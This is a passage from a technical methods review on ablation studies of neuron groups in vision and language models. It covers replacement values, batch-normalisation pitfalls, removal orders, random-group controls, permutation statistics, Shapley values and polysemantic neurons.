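The choice of value can reverse the conclusion, as *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) showed in a language model. Yavuz gave the small model Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers, and selected twelve neurons mainly by how much damage zeroing them did. Zeroing all twelve lowered the margin (the score of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one) by 27%, while zeroing twelve random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. On ten new questions, zeroing the selected neurons lowered the margin by 24%.

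But when Yavuz gave these neurons the values they had on other capital questions, the margin stayed the same. Replacing their activations with their means also had almost no effect. The activations were nearly constant, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation from the average of only 0.12. Later layers depended on this constant signal, so removing it did damage, but there was no sign that the neurons carried information about the particular question. They may still have carried information that all the questions shared, such as the two-answer format, because the swapped-in values all came from other capital questions.

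However, Yavuz found that zeroing the selected neurons in a larger model, Qwen3-1.7B, did about as much damage as resampling them on a second set of questions, which required two steps of reasoning.

There is similar evidence from vision, although it concerns tokens instead of neurons. DINOv3 is a family of vision transformers that learned without labels. Besides the tokens for image patches, these networks have four extra tokens called registers, which don't belong to any part of the image. Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, replaced the registers in every layer and measured accuracy on ImageNet:

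| Replacement for the registers | Accuracy | Similarity of patch activations to the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 1.000 |
| Zero | 25.4% | 0.584 |
| Mean | 62.1% | 0.999 |
| Random noise with the same mean and variance | 62.0% | 0.998 |
| Registers from other images | 62.0% | 0.998 |

Zeroing the registers, without trying other replacements, would have suggested that the network needs the information they hold about each image. The milder replacements can still reveal a real dependence. When Parodi and colleagues replaced the token that summarises the whole image with its mean, accuracy fell to 0.1%, the level expected from guessing among 1,000 classes.

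A sensible test of a concept group replaces its neurons' activations with zero and, separately, with at least one other value. If only zeroing harms the network's performance, the network probably depends on the usual level of the activations rather than on the information they carry about the image.

### Damage through normalisation

Many networks normalise activations to keep them in a steady range, and this can spread the effect of an unusual value to neurons that have nothing to do with the concept. Convolutional networks often use batch normalisation. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it turns a neuron's input x into

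y = γ(x − μ)/σ + β

where γ and β are learned. During testing, μ and σ are stored estimates of the mean and standard deviation of x from training. They don't change when the experimenter removes neurons from the layer before.

Suppose x had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in training, and the removed group always contributed about 3. After zeroing, the mean is 2, but the network still subtracts 5 and divides by 2. With γ = 1 and β = 0, the average y is −1.5 instead of 0. If x is roughly normally distributed, y is positive on about 7% of images instead of half, so ReLU sets the neuron's output to zero on most images, even if the neuron detects wheels. Replacing the group's activations with their mean instead of zero would have avoided the shift.

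*EagleEye* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found that outdated statistics of this kind are a major reason networks perform so badly immediately after pruning. Its method freezes all weights, resets the stored means and variances, and recomputes them by running the pruned network on part of the training set. In MobileNet V1, a compact image classifier, accuracy measured after this step predicted accuracy after retraining much better than accuracy measured before it. Retraining also updates the statistics, but it changes the weights as well.

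If a convolution and then batch normalisation directly follow the removed neurons, recomputing the statistics makes zero and the mean practically equivalent. They differ only by a constant contribution to each later neuron, and the new μ subtracts it. (Small differences can remain at the edges of the image, where convolutions usually pad the feature map with zeros.)

Recomputing the statistics doesn't repair all the damage from pruning. Zhan, Chen and Hu (2026), in *Adaptive Signal Resuscitation*, removed 90% of the individual weights of a ResNet-50 and tested it on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 28.0% with recomputed statistics alone, and 55.6% when they also rescaled each channel to bring its variance closer to the original, with the same weights removed. The rescaling changes the surviving weights, so the higher figure doesn't measure functional redundancy as defined here. A report on a pruning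 test should state which repairs the experimenter made, and ideally give accuracy with and without recomputed statistics. The images used for these repairs should come from the training set, as they did in this study.

To match pruning, the experimenter also has to set the activation to zero after batch normalisation and ReLU, where it enters the next layer. A zero inserted before batch normalisation comes out as β − γμ/σ, which can be far from zero.

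Vision transformers generally use layer normalisation, which computes its statistics anew for each token, so they can't become outdated. Li and Janson write it in a simplified form that divides a token's list of numbers by the list's geometric length. For example, the list (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). If removing a neuron changes the 3 to 0, the list (0, 4) becomes (0, 1), so the second number rises from 0.8 to 1 even though the pruning left the 4 unchanged. Recomputing the statistics can't fix this distortion, but replacing the neuron's activation with a value close to its usual one keeps it small.

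### In what order should the neurons go?

For the group of ten in a layer of 512, the main schedules are:

| Schedule | Neurons removed | Runs | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | each member alone | 10 | find members that the network needs even when all the others are present |
| Cumulative, in random order | 1, 2, … up to 10 members | 91 for ten orders | trace the accuracy curve |
| All but one | nine members | 10 | see how well each member can replace the other nine |
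| Whole group | all ten members | 1 | see whether neurons outside the group can replace it |
| Everything except the group | the other 502 neurons | 1 | see what the group can do alone |

Cumulative pruning needs to be repeated in several orders because a single order may happen to begin with the most or least important neurons. Morcos and colleagues used ten random orders and showed how much the results varied. Some studies instead rank the neurons first. *Quantitative Performance Assessment of CNN Units via Topological Entropy Calculation* (2021) ranked a layer's neurons by how regularly they respond to a class, and removed them from either end of the ranking. In one direction, accuracy on the class reached zero after about 38 neurons were removed, which was worse than with every neuron in the layer set to zero. This can happen when pruning removes neurons that offset the effects of the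 remaining ones in the trained network, as with the two copies with weights of 5 and −4. A collapse in accuracy partway through pruning therefore doesn't prove that the neuron just removed held unique information.

An experimenter can also look for the worst case by removing, at each step, the neuron whose removal hurts performance most. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) did this for individual classes. The search should use different images from the final measurement, because it favours neurons that look important by chance.

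Researchers can test every subset of a small group. Yavuz did so for each set of twelve neurons, which has 4,096 subsets including the empty one. Testing all 4,096 on 5,000 test images would take about 20 million classifications, roughly as many as 17 passes through ImageNet's training images.

To test for redundancy within the group, an experimenter can first remove the other 502 neurons, so that they can't compensate for missing members, and then compare the full group with parts of it. But setting 98% of the layer to zero may make accuracy collapse regardless of what information the group carries. Replacing the removed neurons' activations with mean values or fitted constants instead of zeros makes this less likely. An easier measure than accuracy over 1,000 classes also helps, such as whether dog classes still score higher on pictures of dogs than on other pictures.

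### Accuracy on which images?

Overall accuracy can hide almost all of the damage. Suppose that five of 1,000 equally common classes depend on a group, and that removing it lowers accuracy on them from 80% to 0%. Mean accuracy then falls by only

5 × 80 / 1,000 = 0.4 percentage points

Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet to recognise 365 types of places. When they removed a neuron that detects beds, overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, which is within a tolerance of half a point, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 points on bedrooms.

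The main measure should therefore be accuracy on the classes that use the concept. The experimenter should choose these classes by their content, for instance all dog breeds, rather than by how much their accuracy drops after pruning. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so a single image changes a class's accuracy by two percentage points, and the worst of 1,000 classes will often show a noticeable drop by chance. An experimenter interested in the worst class should compare its drop with that of the worst class after removing a random group of neurons.

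Class accuracy can also mislead, because it counts only images that belong to the class. A network that labelled every picture "Maltese dog" would score 100% on Maltese dogs. Removing neurons can push a network towards overusing a label in this way. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, accuracy on some ImageNet classes improved after a tenth or a quarter of the neurons in one layer of VGG-19 were removed. It therefore helps to count how many other images the network assigns to the class as well. For a dog group, it also helps to separate errors between breeds from errors where the network labels a dog as something else.

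Accuracy also doesn't reflect damage until the predicted class changes. Suppose a network gives a photograph of a Maltese dog a score of 12 for "Maltese dog" and 8 for "shih-tzu", its second choice. The logit margin, the correct class's score minus the highest other score, is 4. If removing each neuron lowers the margin by 1.5, it falls to 2.5, then 1, then −0.5. Accuracy on this image changes only at the third removal, so the first two neurons seem redundant although they contributed as much as the third.

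Yavuz's experiments on three small language models suggest that neurons can look interchangeable partly because the model was already close to changing its answer. For the question "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", copying the activations of twelve neurons from a simpler question often changed the answer from "Scar" to "Simba". For some questions, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This was true of 13 of the 15 questions with an initial margin below 4, but of only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz calls the comparison exploratory and chose the cut-off after seeing some of the data.

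The usual loss, −log p, where p is the probability assigned to the correct class, also shows gradual damage. But a few images with very small p can dominate the average loss, and both loss and margin change when all scores shrink by the same factor, even though no prediction changes. Li and Janson measure loss against the intact network's predictions instead of the true labels, which also detects changes that cancel out in accuracy. A good report gives accuracy on the relevant classes along with the margin or the loss. All of these measures use the original readout, so they test only functional redundancy.

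### Matched random groups

Removing any ten neurons may do some harm, so the damage from removing a concept group means little without a comparison. Hod and colleagues compared each cluster with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. This controls for the number of neurons and the depth of the layer, but the random neurons may have smaller activations and outgoing weights, and so contribute less to the next layer, whatever they detect. Zhou and colleagues found that neurons with larger incoming weights tended to cause a larger drop in overall accuracy when removed.

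*PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, matches units more closely. For each unit of interest, it compares every other unit by adding the difference in mean activation to the difference in the size of the outgoing weights, then picks the ten units with the smallest totals. For a group of vision neurons, an experimenter could list the 20 best matches for each member and draw one at random from each list, without using any neuron twice. Both differences should first be put on a common scale, such as standard deviations, or the one with larger numbers will determine the match. It also makes sense to match how often the neurons are active, because zeroing affects a rarely active neuron differently from a constantly active one.

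Even after such matching, neurons in a concept group differ from random neurons because they tend to be active on the same images. Their contributions therefore add up, while those of random neurons partly cancel out. If ten contributions each have a standard deviation of 1, their sum has a standard deviation of 10 if they are perfectly correlated, but only about 3.2 if they are independent. A second control can account for this by removing ten neurons that the same method grouped under another concept, such as "wheel". If this hurts performance on dog classes as much as removing the dog group does, the damage isn't specific to dogs.

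The experimenter also has to decide whether random groups may contain other dog neurons. Excluding them gives a clean comparison between dog neurons and the rest. Drawing only from them tests whether this group matters more than other dog neurons.

### How many groups, and how many networks?

If b of w random groups do at least as much damage as the concept group, the p-value is

p = (b + 1)/(w + 1)

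*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the conditions under which this formula is exact, including that no draw repeats another or the original. The added 1 counts the concept group itself. If nothing distinguishes it from 100 random groups, it is one of 101 groups that are equally likely to do the most damage. The lowest possible p-value is therefore 1/101, or about 0.0099, which occurs when none of the random groups does as much damage as the concept group. Many programs report b/w instead, which would give zero in that case. According to *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016), most published p-values from such tests are too low by about one divided by the number of draws.

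With 19 random groups, the lowest possible p-value is 1/20 = 0.05, which just meets the usual threshold for a single test. Hod and colleagues had many clusters per network and combined their ranks into one p-value, then corrected for the number of tests. To test each of 50 concept groups separately, an experimenter could divide the threshold by 50, which gives 0.001 and requires at least 999 random groups for each concept group.

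To support redundancy, the experimenter has to show that the drop in accuracy is below the tolerance, even allowing for sampling error. A high p-value is not enough, because the experiment may have been too small to detect the damage. Suppose there are 5,000 pictures of dogs, and after the removal the network gets 100 wrong that it used to get right and 80 right that it used to get wrong. Accuracy has fallen by 20/5,000, or 0.4 percentage points. The standard error is about √(100 + 80)/5,000, or 0.27 points, so the 95% confidence interval extends to a drop of about 0.9 points. This result supports redundancy if the tolerance is one point, but not if it is half a point. The calculation requires using the same images before and after the removal.

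Using more images and random groups makes the result more certain for the network tested, but not for others of the same design. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10, varying only the starting weights, the order of the training images and the learning rate. The networks differed considerably in how well they withstood cumulative ablation and appeared to fall into separate clusters, so a single network could have come from any of them.

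Hod and colleagues trained five networks for each of their smaller designs but used one pretrained network for each ImageNet design. Neurons have no fixed counterparts across networks, so the experimenter has to form the "dog face" group again in each one, and it may not always have ten members. For a claim about the design, each network counts as one observation, so five networks with 100 random groups each provide five observations rather than 500.

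## What can be inferred from the shape of an accuracy curve?

Very different groups of neurons can produce the same accuracy curve. This is easy to see in small invented groups, where we know exactly what information each neuron carries.

Suppose that half of the test images show a dog and half do not. A group has four neurons with activations x₁ to x₄, and the next unit predicts "dog" if

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ > t

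where t is a fixed threshold. A unit that gives the same answer for every image is right half the time, so 50% means that the prediction no longer depends on the image.

### Four copies

Let each neuron output 1 if the image shows a dog and 0 if it doesn't. The sum is 4 for dogs and 0 for everything else. The table shows the accuracy for two thresholds and several replacement values:

| Threshold | Value given to removed neurons | None removed | One | Two | Three | All four |
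|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 1.8 | 0.5 (the mean) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 3.2 | 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3.2 | 0.5 (the mean) | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3.2 | 0.9 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

In the first row, two copies give a sum of 2 for dogs, which meets the threshold, but one copy gives only 1. The remaining copy still distinguishes dogs from other images perfectly, and a threshold of 0.5 would be enough to use it. An experimenter might wrongly conclude that the network needs the information in two neurons. In the third row, removing one copy ruins the prediction, although the other three are identical to it.

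The replacement value matters because, for a unit that adds up its inputs, a constant input has the same effect as a change of threshold. If three of the four neurons are fixed at a constant c, the remaining one has to exceed t − 3c. With t = 1.8 and c at the mean of 0.5, that threshold is 0.3, which separates 1 from 0. With t = 3.2, the mean leaves a threshold of 1.7, which is too high for a neuron whose value is at most 1, but a fitted constant of 0.9 leaves 0.5. Fitting the constants therefore amounts to fitting a new threshold.

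So where accuracy suddenly falls depends on both the threshold and the number of copies. A fall at the first removal gives no particular reason to think the neurons are copies. If the four neurons each detected a different body part that some other animals also have, and the network required all four, accuracy would fall just as suddenly.

### Three groups behind one straight line

If each neuron instead detects a different quarter of the dogs, such as a different set of breeds, and t is 0.5, each removal makes the network miss another quarter of the dogs. Accuracy falls from 100% to 87.5%, 75%, 62.5% and 50%. These neurons are not redundant. Knowing whether an image shows a dog takes one bit, and the last remaining detector supplies only about 0.14 bits, whereas the last copy in the previous example supplied the whole bit.

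Exact copies can also produce such a steady decline, so it doesn't show that every neuron contributes something of its own. Suppose that the rest of the layer adds 0, 1, 2 or 3 to the sum, each on a quarter of the images in both classes, and that t is 3.5. This extra amount might depend on brightness and is unrelated to whether the image shows a dog. With all four copies in place, dogs score at least 4 and other images at most 3. Removing one copy lowers the dogs with no extra amount to 3, so the network misses them. After the next removal, it also misses the dogs with an extra 1, and so on. Accuracy again falls by 12.5 points each time, although a single copy has all the information about dogs.

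Averaging over several orders of removal can also produce the straight line. If only one of the four neurons affects accuracy, removing it lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%. After k removals in random order, the chance that it has been removed is k/4, so average accuracy is again 87.5%, 75%, 62.5% and 50%, although accuracy in each individual run falls in a single step.

Single removals can tell the three groups apart, provided the experimenter saves the list of misclassified images:

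- If the neurons detect different breeds, each single removal costs 12.5 points, and the network misses different dogs each time.
- If they are copies, each single removal also costs 12.5 points, but the network always misses the same dogs.
- If one neuron does all the work, its removal costs 50 points and the others cost nothing.

Comparing the lists of images affected by removing each neuron is more informative when the lists differ, because the two neurons are then not interchangeable in the network as it stands. When the lists agree, the neurons may be copies, or the images may be so hard to classify that any loss of evidence changes the prediction.

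### Copies with independent noise

Neurons with the same tuning can still add information. Let each activation be 1 plus noise for dogs and 0 plus noise for other images, where the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and independent between neurons. If the next unit averages the n remaining neurons and predicts "dog" above one half, its accuracy is

Φ(√n / 2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Four neurons give about 84%, three give 81%, two give 76% and one gives 69%. (A unit with fixed weights and t = 2 gives the same numbers if the removed neurons take their mean of 0.5. With zeros, the figures are 84%, 80%, 71% and 57%.)

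All four neurons have the same average response to dogs, so comparing average responses would not distinguish them. Each neuron still improves accuracy, just as repeating a measurement of a length reduces the error. The curve would be the same if the neurons instead detected ears, snouts, fur and tails, each with independent errors of the same size.

Real vision networks can contain something similar. Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, kept random subsets of the neurons in a network's last hidden layer and set the others to zero without retraining. They drew 500 subsets of each size. In a network with 512 such neurons, trained on CIFAR-10, a subset of about 100 still classified nearly all the training images correctly. On test images, larger subsets continued to help. Beyond the critical size of about 100, the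 error exceeded that of an ensemble of 20 networks by an amount proportional to 1/√w, where w is the number of neurons kept. Halving this excess therefore takes four times as many neurons. (In the invented group, the error eventually falls faster than this as neurons are added, so the resemblance is only qualitative.)

Doimo and colleagues also had evidence besides the curve. Linear regression could reconstruct almost the whole layer from a large enough subset of its neurons, and the reconstruction errors were nearly uncorrelated between neurons, as expected of independent noise. Smaller subsets left larger and more correlated errors, which suggests that these subsets lacked some of the features. The effect appeared only in networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and for long enough to classify all training images correctly.

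Their result concerns random subsets of a hundred or more neurons, so it doesn't imply that any two neurons with the same label are noisy copies. It also shows that the choice of images can change the curve's shape, since accuracy on the training images stayed level over a range where accuracy on new images declined.

Sudden drops in accuracy like those of the four exact copies may be less common in a last layer than in the invented groups. An image classifier predicts the class with the highest score, so shrinking all the scores in proportion does little harm. Inside the network, the same shrinking can push a value below a threshold and change the result.

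### When the curve stays flat

If removing an entire group has no effect, the network may not use the group, or neurons outside it may do the same job. Suppose there are four exact copies outside the group and t is 1.8. The group's outgoing weights could be 0, which makes the sum for dogs 4, or 1, which makes it 8. Either way, accuracy stays at 100% however many members the experimenter removes.

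Zeroing the four outside copies, so that only the group remains, distinguishes these cases. Accuracy falls to 50% in the network that doesn't use the group and stays at 100% in the other. But this test can fail for the same reason as before. With six outside copies and t = 5, the network doesn't need the group, but the group's sum of 4 is too low on its own. Setting the outside copies to their mean of 0.5 instead of zero adds 3, for a sum of 7 for dogs and 3 for other images, and accuracy returns to 100%. If the group's outgoing weights were zero, accuracy would still be 50%, even if its neurons detected dogs perfectly.

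According to Casper and colleagues, a neuron may be prunable because it is rarely active, its outgoing weights are small, or later layers discard its activation. The small digit classifier in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* seems to have contained such neurons. Removing any one of four neurons in its 20-neuron first hidden layer had little effect, in one case lowering accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points. Training had hardly changed these four neurons' incoming weights from their random starting values, so they had probably learned little that another neuron could replace.

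The same paper removed groups of neurons with similar incoming weights from VGG-19, a much larger network. In one layer, accuracy changed little when the share of removed neurons rose from 10% to 25%. The paper suggests that other neurons or layers may represent the same features, but accuracy would also change little if the network made little use of the removed neurons.

Backup from outside the group may also depend on how much the experimenter removes. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reports that, in two language models, backup neurons contributed more after two main neurons were removed together than after either was removed alone.

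### Does removing two neurons do more damage than expected?

One way to look for substitutes is to compare joint removals with single ones. Let D(S) be the drop in accuracy after removing the set S. For neurons i and j, the excess is

D({i, j}) − D({i}) − D({j})

If two exact copies feed a unit with a threshold of 0.5, removing either has no effect, but removing both costs 50 points. The excess is 50, which suggests that each neuron stands in for the other. The test is less reliable for the groups of four:

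| Group | Drop after one removal | Drop after two | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies, t = 1.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies, t = 3.2 | 50 | 50 | −50 |
| Detectors of different breeds | 12.5 | 25 | 0 |
| Noisy copies (removed neurons at their mean) | 3.46 | 8.11 | +1.19 |

With a threshold of 1.8, the two copies left after removing any pair are enough, so testing every pair would reveal nothing. An effect would appear only after removing three neurons. With a threshold of 3.2, the excess is negative because removing one neuron already does all the possible damage. The noisy copies have a positive excess even though each provides information that the others lack. A positive excess therefore shows that one neuron partly makes up for the loss of the other, but not that they carry the same information.

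Researchers disagree about what the sign of the excess means. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* takes a positive excess as evidence of redundancy. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), which examines a model of biological cells, takes joint effects smaller than the sum of the single effects as redundancy. These readings fit different arrangements of neurons. When two neurons work in parallel, each can compensate for the loss of the other, so serious damage begins only when both are removed. When one neuron acts through another, removing either interrupts the same process, and removing both adds little. The copies with thresholds of 1.8 and 3.2 show that the excess depends on how the next unit combines the neurons, even when they carry exactly the same information.

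Neurons 12 and 19 in the digit classifier both detect the digit six and seemed to compensate for each other. They illustrate the value and the limits of the test. The intact network classified 94.6% of handwritten digits correctly. Removing neuron 12 lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, and removing neuron 19 lowered it by 11.6.

But neither neuron was mainly a detector of sixes. Removing neuron 12 reduced accuracy by more than 80 points on the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, but by only about 30 on 6. Neuron 19 mattered mostly for the digit 1. A method that labels each neuron with its main concept would probably not have grouped the two under "six", so an experimenter who removed only the "six" group could miss an important substitute.

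The sixes that the network still recognised without neuron 12 may also have had small margins. If so, removing a neuron that had little in common with neuron 12 could have changed those predictions too.

Another pair supports this caution. Removing neurons 5 and 10 together improved accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.16 points, more than the sum of the gains from removing them separately (3.14 and 0.45 points). Neither removal caused a loss that the other neuron could make up for. The extra gain may have come from several images that needed both changes to cross the boundary between two digits. All of these pairwise results come from one trained network and were not compared with matched pairs.

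### Testing all 64 subsets of a group

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) tested every subset of a group of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, they looked for groups of neurons that repeatedly influenced the same predictions. One group has six neurons, each in a different layer, and promotes words that start with a vowel after the article "an".

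To test redundancy within the group, Shilov and colleagues set all the other neurons in these six layers to zero, except four that are important for a large share of all texts. They then tried all 64 subsets of the group's six members on 100 pieces of text. For each subset, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the model's probabilities for the next word moved from those of the intact model. The divergence is zero if the probabilities don't change.

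| Members kept | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except the layer-14 and layer-5 neurons | 0.65 |
| All except the layer-14, layer-5 and layer-12 neurons | 2.20 |
| Layer-14 neuron only | 0.68 |
| Layer-14 and layer-5 neurons | 0.07 |
| Layer-5 and layer-12 neurons | about 0.2 |
| None | 4.56 |

The six neurons are essential as a group under these conditions, and some can replace others. Removing them one at a time would have made each one seem unimportant. The layer-14 neuron has by far the strongest effect by itself, but the layer-5 and layer-12 neurons can largely replace it.

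The order of removal can also change a curve considerably, as the table shows. The divergence is still 0.07 after four removals if the layer-14 and layer-5 neurons are removed last, but it reaches 2.20 after three if they are removed first, followed by the layer-12 neuron. An average over random orders would hide this difference, so it helps to plot the best and worst subset of each size as well.

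Shilov and colleagues describe the group as a form of redundant voting, in which neurons contribute unequally but can partly substitute for one another. Other groups behaved differently. In a group of seven neurons that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

These results don't carry over directly to a concept group in one layer of a vision network. The six neurons are in different layers, so removing an early one can change the input of a later one. The 100 texts were also among those on which tests had already shown the group to be necessary and sufficient. But the procedure would work for a small concept group in a vision network.

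### Why an average contribution doesn't reveal redundancy

Another approach gives each neuron a single score that takes all subsets into account. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, adapted the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a group's earnings fairly among its members. Let V(S) be the network's accuracy when only the neurons in S are intact, and let n be the total number of neurons. Neuron i receives

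φᵢ = (1/n) Σ_S [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S. Equivalently, imagine restoring the neurons one at a time in random order. The score is the average increase in accuracy at the moment neuron i returns.

For the groups of four neurons, with zeros for the missing ones, the increases in percentage points are:

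| Group | First to return | Second | Third | Fourth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies, t = 1.8 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Copies, t = 3.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 12.5 |
| Detectors of different breeds | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

Every neuron in every group has a Shapley value of 12.5 points. Neurons that are exchangeable in every subset have equal Shapley values, and the values add up to the difference between the accuracy with all neurons and with none. Four exchangeable neurons therefore share the 50 points equally, whether they are copies or divide the breeds between them. The individual increases in accuracy as neurons are added contain the same information as an accuracy curve read from right to left, but averaging them removes the curve's shape.

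Shapley values are still useful for finding neurons that matter only in combination. With t = 1.8, removing any one copy has no effect, so ranking neurons by the effect of removing each one alone would put the copies at the bottom. Shapley values also distinguish a group that the network doesn't use from one with outside backup, as long as the calculation includes the outside neurons. Unused neurons get zero, but if four group members and four outside neurons are all copies and t is 1.8, each of the eight gets 50/8 = 6.25 points.

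Ghorbani and Zou estimated the scores for the 17,216 neurons of Inception-v3 by sampling random orders of the neurons. They replaced the output of each removed neuron with its mean and left the weights unchanged. Removing the ten neurons with the highest scores lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random neurons made no difference. They also scored neurons for individual classes such as "zebra". Removing the neurons with the highest scores for a class lowered accuracy on that class more than removing the neurons that ranked highest when each was removed alone.

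They also trained a smaller network, SqueezeNet, with dropout, which encourages redundancy. Its scores were closer to zero than those of a network trained without dropout, as expected if more neurons shared the credit for the same work. But the scores could equally be low because the neurons contribute little, and removing the 30 highest-scoring neurons still destroyed the network's performance.

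### Filling in a missing neuron from the others

A more direct test is to predict the removed activation from the surviving neurons and insert the prediction in its place. The next unit then receives its usual kind of input, but no information beyond what the surviving neurons carry. For the four copies with t = 3.2, zeroing one neuron lowers accuracy to 50%, while filling it in from another copy restores 100%. With the detectors of different breeds, accuracy stays at 87.5%, because the remaining three don't detect the breeds that the removed one did. With the noisy copies, it stays at 81%, which is the highest accuracy possible with three of them.

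Safaai, Landau and colleagues (*Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, 2026) used this test on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They removed 2,720 neurons one at a time, without retraining, and recorded how much the loss increased. When it rose by more than 0.001, they also reconstructed the missing neuron's activation from eight others in the same layer. This reduced the damage in 84.3% of cases, and the median recovery was 68.7%. Much of the damage from removing a neuron therefore came from losing information that could be recovered from other neurons in its layer.

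Some of the recovery may have come from restoring the neuron's usual level of activation rather than its information about the image. Comparing the reconstruction with the neuron's mean would distinguish these effects. In the example with t = 3.2, the mean alone is enough to compensate for removing one copy.

The recovery had a correlation of 0.42 with how well the other neurons could predict the missing activation, but only 0.23 with how informative the neuron was about the network's margin for the correct class. Safaai and colleagues conclude that a neuron's relevance to the task and its replaceability are separate properties, so a neuron that detects dogs very well can still be easy to replace.

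### Which test should come next?

The table lists common curve shapes, the explanations that fit them and a test that can help to decide between those explanations.

| Accuracy as more neurons go | Possible explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Level, then a sudden fall | Copies with a low threshold; different features that together provide more evidence than the network needs | Keep one member and set the others to a fitted constant. If accuracy returns, that member is enough. |
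| Sudden fall at the first removal | Copies with a high threshold; different features that the network requires together; damage caused by zeros | Try the mean, then fill in the missing neuron from the survivors. |
| Straight decline | Detectors of different subtypes; copies, on images with different amounts of other evidence; one essential neuron, averaged over random orders | Remove members singly and compare which images the network gets wrong. |
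| Decline that becomes steeper | Copies with independent noise; unreliable detectors of different features | Cover one feature, such as the snout, and see whether all members respond less. |
| Level even without the whole group | Unused group; backup outside the group; damage too small to change predictions | Keep only the group, with all other neurons at their means, and measure the margin as well as accuracy. |
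| Lower partway through than at the end | Members whose effects on later neurons normally offset one another | Remove the offsetting members together, or fill in the missing ones from the survivors. |

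## What else about the network or the images could explain the result?

Suppose an experimenter removes a "dog face" group, using carefully chosen replacement values, and accuracy on dog breeds hardly changes. The group may be redundant, but later layers may also have compensated for the loss, or the photographs may have shown each dog's coat and legs clearly enough for the network to identify the breed without the face. A large drop is ambiguous too, because some of the removed neurons may have responded to things other than dogs.

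### Neurons that respond to several things

Removing a polysemantic neuron can affect every class that depends on it. If a "dog face" neuron also responds to mazes, the network may get worse at recognising mazes. An experimenter who looks only at overall accuracy will then think the group is less redundant for recognising dogs than it is. Measuring accuracy on dog breeds separately removes most of this bias, and listing the other classes that lost accuracy shows what else the neurons were used for.

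Polysemantic neurons outside the group bias the result the other way. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) describes neurons in CLIP's vision transformer with short lists of texts. One neuron's list includes a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and the neck folds of a Bullmastiff, a dog breed. A method that gives each neuron a single label might well label this one "limousine" and leave it out of every dog group. If this neuron helps the network recognise dogs after the dog group is pruned, unrelated neurons will seem to have provided backup, when in fact the grouping missed a dog neuron.

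Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, split such neurons by looking at what activates them in the layer before. Their method assumes that each concept reaches the neuron through its own circuit, a set of connected neurons in earlier layers. For neuron k with activation aₖ, the contribution of neuron i in the previous layer is

Rᵢ = aᵢ · ∂aₖ/∂aᵢ

This is the earlier neuron's activation times the rate at which neuron k responds to it. Suppose, for example, that aₖ = max(0, 2 × fur + 3 × grid), where "fur" and "grid" are two neurons in the previous layer:

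| Picture | Fur | Grid | aₖ | Contribution of fur | Contribution of grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hairy dog | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Hairier dog | 2.5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Maze | 0 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 |

The contributions separate the maze from the dogs, even though the activation of neuron k doesn't. PURE computes the contributions for the 100 images that activate a neuron most strongly and uses them to group the images into clusters, usually two. Each cluster defines a "virtual neuron", and a new image belongs to the cluster whose average contributions are closest to its own.

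In the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50, clustering by contributions separated lipstick from boars for one neuron, and white spots on dark round objects from white spots on bird wings for another. It also gave more distinct sets of image crops, as judged by CLIP, than clustering by the layer's activations, which reflect everything in the photograph. For a neuron that responds to vegetation on the horizon, the activations differ between pictures with boats and pictures with aeroplanes, although neither object affects the neuron's response.

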